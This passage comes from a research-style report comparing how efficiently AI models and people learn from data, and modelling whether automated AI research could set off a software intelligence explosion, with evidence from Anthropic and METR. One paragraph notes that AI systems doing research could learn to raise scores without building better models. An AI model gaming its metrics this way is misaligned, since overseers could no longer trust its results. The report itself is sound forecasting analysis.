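Parameter updates also work in some narrow industrial uses. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. Methods designed to learn new configurations without forgetting old ones reduced cost measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. But the task stayed much the same throughout, which makes it easier to retain what was learned earlier. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Lenton et al., 2026) found that when tasks change more, agents that rewrite their own notes and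 tools can also forget severely.

The successful training in *Continual-ARC* also relied on a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, to show the student what it should have done. The paper tested two methods that didn't need a teacher, and neither worked. An agent working on an unsolved problem would have no such teacher.

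## How models compare with human learners

People learn unfamiliar work after encountering far less language than a model trains on. Some writers treat this gap as proof that today's models learn badly. Others think most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, because people also learn from their senses, inherit a brain shaped by evolution, and start each new task with years of experience.

### The gap in words

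In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes nearly 12 million words a year, or 210 million by age 18. He rounds this to 200 million tokens and says frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, a difference he calls "close to a million fold".

His own figures mostly give less than that. The ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion, and it reaches a million only at 200 trillion. Leading open models have been trained on about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which gives a ratio of 75,000 to 200,000.

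The ratio also depends on how many words the person has encountered. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates upper and lower bounds for people by age 20, and Warstadt and colleagues give a range for children. The table compares these estimates with the 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, used to train Alibaba's Qwen3.

| Person | Words encountered | How many times more Qwen3 used |
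|---|---|---|
| Child of 12 | 24 to 84 million | 320,000 to 1.1 million |
| Adult of 20 who heard little language and didn't read | 30 million | 900,000 |
| Adult of 20 who heard a lot of language | 200 million | 135,000 |
| The same adult, if also a keen reader | 400 million | 68,000 |

Models train on roughly a million times as much language as someone who grew up hearing very little, but closer to 100,000 times as much as a typical adult has heard. People who hear little language matter to this comparison because they also learn to speak and reason. Frank notes that a child who hears much less language than average can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

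These ratios compare how much data models and people use, but not what they learn from it. A large model knows about far more subjects than any person. It is also trained to predict the next token, a task people do badly. According to a LessWrong discussion, *How does the human brain compare to deep learning on sample efficiency*, even OpenAI's first GPT model was apparently better at this than people. One contributor argues that conversation is only a side effect of this training, so a model needs an enormous amount of text to become decent at conversation.

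A fairer comparison is between people and models trained on about as many words as a child encounters. The BabyLM winners did well on grammar, but Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-like amounts of text produce incoherent "autocomplete" at best and cannot learn a new task from the prompt. The gap between these models and people is therefore much smaller for grammar than for general reasoning.

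### Data from the senses

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a child takes in about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes through the eyes by age four, assuming 2 million optic nerve fibres that each carry 10 bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours. That is 57 times as much data as 10 trillion tokens of text, at two bytes per token.

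LeCun's rate per fibre was probably about eight times too high. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) estimates that the human retina, with about a million output cells, sends data at roughly the speed of an Ethernet connection. If that speed is 10 million bits a second, each cell sends 10 bits a second, whereas LeCun assumed 80. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a similar figure, 7.5 bits a second, from recordings in mice. LeCun has since made a smaller claim, putting a four-year-old's visual data and all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes each, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

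The table extends these estimates to age 12, or about 200 million waking seconds, and assumes 4 bits per Qwen3 token. The corrected figure adds only 20% for the second eye, because both eyes see mostly the same scene. The last two rows use rates from *The restless brain*, a review of research on brain activity.

| Estimate | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with Qwen3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
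| LeCun, 2024 | 160 million | 3.2 × 10^16 bits | 220 times as much |
| Retina's output, corrected | 12 million | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 17 times as much |
| Retina's output, lower estimate | 1 million | 2 × 10^14 bits | 1.4 times as much |
| Signal reaching the visual cortex | 10,000 | 2 × 10^12 bits | a seventieth as much |

A child may therefore take in far more data than a large model or far less, depending on where in the visual system one measures it. Much of the signal is also repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on why brains and artificial networks differ, gives the example of someone who sits in a room staring at a screen. Patel allows that a person's data could amount to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens if sensory input is included. If the total were 100 billion, Qwen3 would still have used 360 times as much.

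The best evidence against the sensory explanation comes from people who lack a sense. People born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, although Byrnes thinks, without having checked the figure closely, that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. If the quantity of sensory data made people quick learners, blind people should learn much more slowly. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in fewer words than hearing people, and that this is still enough.

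Some direct experience of the world might still matter a great deal. A blind child handles objects, moves around and learns from the results, and Frank notes that such experience gives many words a concrete meaning. A model trained on text has to learn those meanings from other words. But giving models other kinds of data hasn't closed the gap. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, adding images hasn't made models' performance improve much faster with scale, and training on robot data hasn't helped with other tasks.

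### Conversation and choosing what to learn

Children learn language from people who simplify what they say and respond to mistakes. Children can also ask about whatever confuses them, while a model in pre-training learns from whatever text it is given. In theory, a learner who can ask questions needs far fewer examples for some simple learning problems. Frank suggests that chatbots became much better at responding appropriately because developers trained them on human feedback, which is a little like conversation.

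However, children don't seem to choose their lessons especially well. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that they may watch the same video hundreds of times, and that they often explore a new game almost at random. Simplified language doesn't seem to explain their efficiency either, since ordering text from simple to complex mostly failed to help in the BabyLM contests. Nobody has yet given a model years of responsive conversation from the start of its training, so this explanation is harder to rule out than the one based on sensory data.

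### What evolution could supply

Some people see evolution as the human equivalent of pre-training. The main objection is that the genome is too small to store what a trained model stores. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel puts it at 3 gigabytes but adds that only 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, over 2,600 times the genome's 750 megabytes.

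The genome could still specify a good way of learning. Patel thinks evolution probably found the equivalent of training settings and loss functions (the measures of error that training is meant to reduce). Frank describes two similar ideas from psychology. Infants may be born with basic concepts of objects, agents and events, or the structure of their brains may lead them to form such concepts quickly.

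Inherited drives such as curiosity, which leads a child to seek out experiences worth learning from, may help too. DeepMind's Agent57 received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are so rare that most earlier agents learned almost nothing.

Whatever evolution gave people must be quite general. Byrnes points out that people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, although evolution could hardly have prepared them for rockets. This fits the idea that people inherit a learning method better than the idea that they inherit a large store of facts.

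### What people already know

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on earlier knowledge. Forty people first played a simple game without instructions and finished in just under a minute, after about 3,000 key presses. When the researchers redrew the game so that ladders, enemies and the goal were no longer recognisable, another 40 people took 2 minutes and 6,500 key presses. An artificial agent with a reward for curiosity needed about 4 million actions for either version.

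They then built a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, and changed its appearance while keeping its rules and layout. A different group of 120 people played each version:

| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Dangerous objects drawn as treats, and useful ones as dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
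| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

With all the cues hidden, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The true average time may be higher than 20 minutes, because many players gave up.

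Earlier knowledge matters, but the experiment doesn't show that it explains the whole gap. Hiding every visual cue made people about 11 times slower, whereas the agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people in the simpler game. People took about 20 minutes with the cues hidden, or about 60,000 key presses at 3,000 a minute, which is far fewer than the agent's 4 million. Even in this hardest version, people knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that games have goals. The remaining difference could come from this knowledge, from a better way of learning, or from weaknesses in the 2017 agent.

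Knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, the researchers hid rewards in empty space and put a princess in plain view. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as people did.

The opposite test is to give a machine more of people's prior knowledge. A reader of the LessWrong post on sample efficiency that Byrnes had criticised pointed to an agent with built-in concepts of objects, physics, other agents and goals, which learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people. Byrnes replied that the agent didn't use deep learning, so it couldn't show that deep learning would be equally quick with the same knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more relevant because they show that a deep-learning model with enough prior knowledge can learn a game from little new data, though not that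 it could acquire that prior knowledge from as little data as a child needs.

### The size of the brain

Larger models need less text, and the brain may be larger than any model. The brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Patel estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 to 30 times larger.

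If the Chinchilla scaling law applies, model size can't explain much of the gap in data efficiency between models and humans. Under that law, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only a factor of 8.5, so a 100,000-fold gap would still be more than 10,000-fold.

Nobody knows how many model parameters correspond to one synapse. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or one bit for every thousand synapses. Other evidence suggests that neurons are more complicated than the units in artificial networks. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron. But much of that detail may have nothing to do with thinking, just as a full physical description of a transistor includes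 more than whether it is on or off.

The Chinchilla limit may also not apply to a different style of training. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that the brain learns by having far more connections than its data seem to justify and making very large changes to them. Such a learner would memorise little but generalise well. This would fit the fact that people rarely remember a page of text after one reading, while large language models often do.

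The essay suggests testing the idea by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few, very large steps. Until someone does, the idea is only a possibility. The relationship between brain size and intelligence is also puzzling, since people can cope surprisingly well after losing large parts of the brain early in life.

### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. By 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

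Patel argues that the gap is still 1,000- to 10,000-fold after counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience. Sixteen years is about 90,000 waking hours, so Tesla's total is about 3,700 times as large, but Waymo's is only about 75 times as large. Neither figure measures how much driving data the companies needed, because cars in service keep adding miles.

The LessWrong post argues that a teenager learning to drive is only fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pre-training. Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of practice with Waymo's data is unfair, but proposes a fairer test in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of experience, through virtual worlds, videos and books, and then 30 hours of driving. Byrnes says no current algorithm would become a human-level driver this way. If one could, Byrnes argues, somebody would already have used it, because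 it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

The post's author replied that such a system might be too big for a car. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, given perhaps two years of varied driving and a few other known techniques, could learn to drive as well as a person.

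Limited memory could explain why no such car is on the road, but a company could still demonstrate the method in a simulator. Two years of driving is also far more than 30 hours. The author accepts that researchers still lack some ideas, especially about how to learn a model of the world that works in new situations. So on this example, Byrnes is right on the narrower point that nobody has yet shown that general experience followed by a few hours of practice is enough for a machine to learn to drive.

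### Three readings of what remains

Byrnes believes the human cortex uses a much better kind of learning algorithm than today's language models do. In this view, the cortex starts with mostly random connections and learns nearly everything with one general method. Byrnes also expects this method to need very little compute, but bases that forecast mainly on estimates of the brain's computation and only slightly on how little data people need.

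One objection to Byrnes is that researchers have proposed many learning rules modelled on the brain, and none has clearly beaten the standard method for training artificial networks. Byrnes could answer that they haven't found the right one. A model that passed the driving test using only known techniques would be much stronger evidence against his view. It would also count against Byrnes if neuroscientists found that the cortex learns in a way that closely resembles existing methods.

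Patel concludes from the Chinchilla limit that people are on a "different scaling curve altogether". This is compatible with Byrnes's conclusion, but Patel claims less, because he doesn't say what the brain does differently or whether anyone is close to copying it. His conclusion would be wrong if a very large model, trained by known methods on about a billion words, became as capable as one trained on trillions. Current evidence supports Patel, but nobody has published an experiment that trained a model nearly that large on so little text.

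The LessWrong post argues the opposite, that known components would close most of the gap. The components it lists are learned models of the world, better reward functions, replay of old experience, synthetic data, larger models and continual learning. According to the post, most of these would probably save data by using more compute, as ensembles and EfficientZero V2 do.

This may well be right for games and robotics, where the comparison is often between an experienced person and an untrained network. It is less convincing for language. Larger models and repeated text might reduce the data needed by perhaps tenfold, and sensory data can't easily explain the rest of the gap, given how well blind people learn. The post also cited first training a model on cellular automata as a way to save both data and compute, but later experiments by Stern and colleagues cast doubt on this.

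The post's interpretation would be wrong if developers combined these components at large scale and the system still needed thousands of times as much experience as a child. Separately, its claim about compute would be wrong if someone found a method that greatly reduced both the data and the compute needed.

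## Whether efficiency gains could feed on themselves

When a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a developer who adopts it can match a rival who has twice as many chips but still uses the old method. Forecasters combine both kinds of improvement into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in compute efficiency

The efficiency trend that a forecaster picks can move the result by years. Suppose some future system needs 10 billion times as much effective compute as today's models, and training compute grows fourfold a year:

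| Yearly gain in compute efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10 billion-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 5.2-fold | 14 |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 9 |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 6 |

The calculation treats the two trends as independent, but because some efficiency gains depend on scale, both would slow if developers stopped adding chips.

### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimated when developers could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how large the model would have to be. Most versions of the forecast then calculated

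training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds per sample × number of samples

The number of samples grew a little more slowly than the number of parameters. Cotra called the seconds per sample the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to determine whether a change in the model's behaviour helped. That might be a second for predicting a word and weeks or more for running a project. Data needs therefore greatly affected the forecast. A horizon 1,000 times longer meant 1,000 times more training compute, and a method that learned from a tenth of the samples would have cut the compute tenfold.

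Another version started from the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, roughly 10^24 FLOP. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about nine times as much, so developers have already passed that figure without matching how people learn.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed about every two to three years, an efficiency gain of roughly 1.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, this figure was low partly because of a worry that benchmark gains overstate gains on useful work. The median forecast was about 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander later argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated progress in software. By February 2026, Anson Ho thought Cotra's latest estimate was probably in the 2030s.

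### The argument for an explosion

Forecasts like these extend trends that human researchers produced. If AI systems did the research, their discoveries could make AI researchers cheaper or better, and those researchers could then make further discoveries. People call the resulting runaway acceleration a software intelligence explosion, because it would happen without more chips. The argument has four premises:

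1. AI takes over AI research.
2. More research effort produces more efficient methods.
3. The returns to that effort are high enough for each gain to bring the next one sooner.
4. Neither compute nor data holds the research back.

The returns to research effort, written r, describe how much efficiency improves as effort accumulates. Doubling the total effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

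To double efficiency, then, researchers must multiply total effort by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But after each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 2, this is 0.71, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, it is 2, and progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

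| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Total time for a 16-fold gain | 31 months | 4 years | 15 years |

With r = 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 41 months, which is impossible, so it must break down at some point. It also assumes that doubling efficiency is as good as doubling the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that this holds exactly only for the efficiency of running models. More efficient training makes models smarter, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given increase in intelligence is worth. Extra copies don't always help either, since even infinitely many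 copies of GPT-2 would contribute little to research.

### Estimates of the returns

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from past rates of progress that the returns could be high enough for the feedback to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They also considered two practical obstacles: training a model from scratch takes months, and testing an idea often takes a lot of compute. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both. If efficiency quadruples, a developer can train an equally good model in three weeks instead of twelve.

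A later paper by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. These are years of total progress at recent rates, and the paper assumes that software supplied about half of that progress. So with compute held constant, three years of total progress would take about six years' worth of software progress.

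Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. When both grow steadily,

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Ho and Whitfill first used the number of published papers as a measure of effort. Their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was very large. They then tried a measure based on OpenAI's compute and staff from 2022 to 2025:

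| Quantity | Continuous growth rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |
| Compute efficiency of language models | 1.1 | 3-fold |

They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for about that share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute 59% of the two combined, and a more careful calculation gave about 75%. Research effort therefore grew at about 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96, which is just below the threshold for an explosion.

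This estimate depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown. Ho's more recent best guess of 10-fold a year corresponds to a growth rate of 2.3, which would make r about 2 if the other inputs stayed the same. Estimates of the pace of software progress therefore vary widely enough to put r on either side of the threshold. Ho also isn't sure how fast efficiency was improving before reasoning models arrived. If the 10-fold rate is recent, applying it to earlier years would overstate r.

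The inputs are uncertain too. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities and other companies, but the calculation counts only OpenAI's own effort. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly. If so, including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r. The calculation also leaves out data. If spending on training data grew faster than the other inputs, including it would lower r.

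Accounting for scale-dependent gains also lowers r. The formula attributes all the growth in efficiency to research effort, although some of it came from using old inventions at larger scale. Figures from Gundlach and colleagues imply that only about 37% of the gain up to 2023, measured on a log scale, would have appeared if compute had stayed at 10^16 FLOP. Multiplying the two estimates above by that share would reduce 0.96 to about 0.35 and 2 to about 0.74.

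That correction is probably too large. Developers already have enormous amounts of compute, so a new invention that scaled like the transformer would immediately bring the full advantage it has at today's scale. The difficulty is finding one, and Ho suspects that such inventions are rare, since researchers would otherwise have found more of them. Ho accepts, though, that a large population of very capable AI researchers might find more.

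### Whether compute would hold research back

AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard formula from economics, in which

research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

If the number of chips for experiments is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%. The returns that matter for an explosion are then a third of r, so the estimate of 0.96 falls to 0.32 and the estimate of 2 falls to 0.67. By this formula, an explosion would require efficiency to be improving a little over 30-fold a year, which is within Ho's 80% interval but well above the best guess.

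The formula doesn't account for experiments coming to need less compute. If a new method halves the compute each experiment needs, researchers can run twice as many on the same chips, so the number of experiments can grow along with the supply of AI labour. This could undo the whole reduction, but only if small experiments are informative enough.

Results from small experiments often don't hold at larger scales. Ho's article quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The reverse also happens. Training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important for larger models. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, a better algorithm may just raise the standard that each new experiment has to meet. Ho and Whitfill cite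 a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Wu, which found that extra labour could substitute for compute if researchers didn't need frontier-scale experiments. If they did need them, labour and compute were strong complements, meaning that neither was much use without the other.

Another formula puts a ceiling on the speed of research. Give compute and labour equal weight and set both to 1 at the start:

speed of research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

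When ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do. If compute stays at 1 and labour becomes infinite, the speed of progress approaches 2^(1/|ρ|). Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2 in its main example, which gives a ceiling of about 30. If ρ were −1, the ceiling would be 2. A ceiling of 30 would allow decades of ordinary software progress in a year, so a compute bottleneck could prevent endless acceleration and still allow a very large jump.

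The field's history offers some evidence against a low ceiling. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, so a strong bottleneck should have shown up by now. This evidence is weaker if progress is limited by the number of experiments run at close to frontier scale, which may not have grown along with total compute.

Ho and Whitfill think better statistics on past progress won't settle these questions, and propose experiments instead. One would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful ideas each team finds. Others would test whether ideas that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or vary algorithms and data separately to see which matters more. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that few organisations can afford the training runs needed to test ideas at frontier scale.

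In February 2026, Ho thought overall that an explosion was less likely than it had seemed before, because training compute appeared to be an important bottleneck. But Ho still gave about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software in one year.

### Dividing the work

Even with plenty of compute, a million AI researchers may not be able to work on the same problem at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) criticises the usual models for ignoring this. The models allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers but set no limit on how fast progress can be. Engineers improving a robot factory have to design a change, install it and test it before they know what to try next, yet the models imply that enough engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes.

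AI research has similar delays. If an improvement takes five two-week experiments, each depending on the one before, extra researchers can't finish in less than ten weeks unless they make the experiments faster or find a way to avoid some of them. The researchers must also combine what they learn and avoid duplicating one another's work. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the tools and methods that make this possible, and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example.

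The outcome then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual conclusion about r still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation could speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

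AI systems that do research have some advantages over human researchers. A new copy starts with everything its predecessor had learned, and copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain when AI systems replace human researchers. But copies also tend to share biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a hundred people would. Developers might eventually overcome this by training them differently.

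Trammell's argument is about the number of researchers, so it is weaker if AI progress comes mainly from each researcher becoming smarter. Nobody has measured how strong the constraint is. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The test would show at what group size extra agents start duplicating work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

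### How much research AI already does

Anthropic published the most detailed figures on the first premise, that AI takes over AI research, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company calculated them. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

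By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, one level below full autonomy, means that Claude does most of a task while people supervise. Over 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous. These figures suggest that AI is taking over research quickly, though Claude's ratings of its own role could be wrong. The figures don't show how much this speeds up the research. A task that Claude leads may have been quick to do by hand, and work that still needs people can delay the rest.

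Choosing what research to do seems harder to automate than carrying it out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says Claude matches skilled people at well-specified experiments but is worse than them at choosing goals. The gap has been closing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in difficult moments from real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

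There is less agreement on how much this speeds up progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that each researcher's output has therefore more than doubled, assuming the code is as good and concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Overall progress rises less than researchers' output, because experiments still take compute and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about 5 times faster to double the overall pace, while Anthropic's statements imply that they would have to work about 40 times faster.

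From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. They estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement, on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

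METR's team guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

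The pace of AI progress also nearly doubled before, without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A single change in how developers train models can therefore bring a similar acceleration. METR's comparison period falls almost entirely after that change, so the 2026 speed-up is in addition to the one in 2024.

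In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI automation as a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

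Whether efficiency gains compound depends on the other premises. Anthropic's evidence strongly supports the claim that AI is taking over research and gives some support to the claim that more effort produces more progress, but it doesn't show that the returns (r) exceed 1. Suppose r is 0.5 and automation suddenly doubles research effort. The next doubling of efficiency would come in half the time, but later doublings would still take longer and longer. An observer in the first year would see the same twofold speed-up whether or not r exceeded 1.

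The assessment does weaken one objection. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from increasing further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Its supply of compute was also still growing, while the argument for a software explosion is about what would happen if compute weren't growing.

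### Which data AI researchers can make

If recent progress came mainly from better data, an explosion would depend on whether AI researchers could keep improving the data. Ho and Whitfill say that learning that better data drove the progress could make an explosion seem less likely. But they add that AI systems can check and filter data, write more varied problems, and help build practice environments, so a feedback loop based on data is also possible.

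This feedback loop would work best where a computer can check the results. An AI model doing research can write a million programming problems, run solutions to them and keep the ones that pass. In mathematics, it can use a proof checker to verify each step. It can also train small models on different selections of web pages to see which selection works best. More capable models could make harder problems and better tests, and training on those could improve the next models.

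Much of AI research can be scored automatically, because training a model produces a loss, a running time and benchmark scores that a computer can record. AI systems could therefore get much better at AI research while remaining mediocre at work that is harder to score. They would still need compute for every training run, and they could learn to improve the scores without making better models.

Other data has to come from the outside world. An AI doing research can't work out for itself whether a negotiation tactic will anger a customer, or what happens when somebody mixes two chemicals for the first time. It could write plausible examples, but training on them would mostly teach the next model the assumptions built into the current one. Some people argue that broad competence requires practice in real situations like these.

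Waiting for outside data limits how much automation can speed up each round of improvement. Suppose a round takes twelve months, including three spent collecting expert demonstrations or results from real use. If AI systems did everything else instantly, a round would still take three months, so progress could be at most four times faster. Hiring more experts would speed up the collection of demonstrations, but it wouldn't shorten a trial that has to run for three months.

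More data-efficient learning would reduce this limit, because each round would need fewer demonstrations and trials. AI researchers could work on improving data efficiency without much outside data. In the NanoGPT Slowrun, for example, agents could try thousands of learning methods and keep the best. But the best method there might not help a large model learn a profession from a few examples, and confirming that it did would require some of the same real-world data that is slow to collect.

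## Whether dangerous AI could come to need little compute

When a given capability takes less compute, the companies that lead AI research benefit, but so do people with far fewer chips. There are two different arguments that these people will be able to get dangerous AI. In one, the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls year after year until small groups can afford it. In the other, somebody discovers a new kind of learning algorithm that needs very little compute from the start. Evidence of gradual spread doesn't show that a breakthrough is coming, and the two would call for different policies.

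### How a capability spreads

The cost of training an AI to do a fixed task can fall quickly. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and about $5 in 2021 because of cheaper chips and better methods. They call this the access effect, because more people can afford the same performance. These improvements also let a developer train a better model on the same budget, which they call the performance effect.

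For example, suppose that a dangerous capability would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and that this requirement falls threefold a year. Three developers with fixed training budgets would reach it at different times:

| Training budget | Years until the budget is enough |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5.2 |

When the smallest developer can train a model with the capability, the largest can train one as good as a model trained with 100 times the compute the capability requires. So the capability spreads, but the largest developer stays ahead. Its lead may grow, because the biggest developers have increased their spending faster than others and now publish little about their best methods.

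Pilz and colleagues conclude that new dangers will usually appear first at a few large developers, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. Those developers could also use their better models for defence, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

A lead doesn't always help, though. Some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model is no more useful, and followers can catch up with a leader who has reached it. Some technologies also favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes adds that an AI's ability to start a pandemic depends on how capable it is, not on whether a better AI exists elsewhere. He also doubts that powerful institutions would use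 their AI to protect everyone, since they have failed to stop gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

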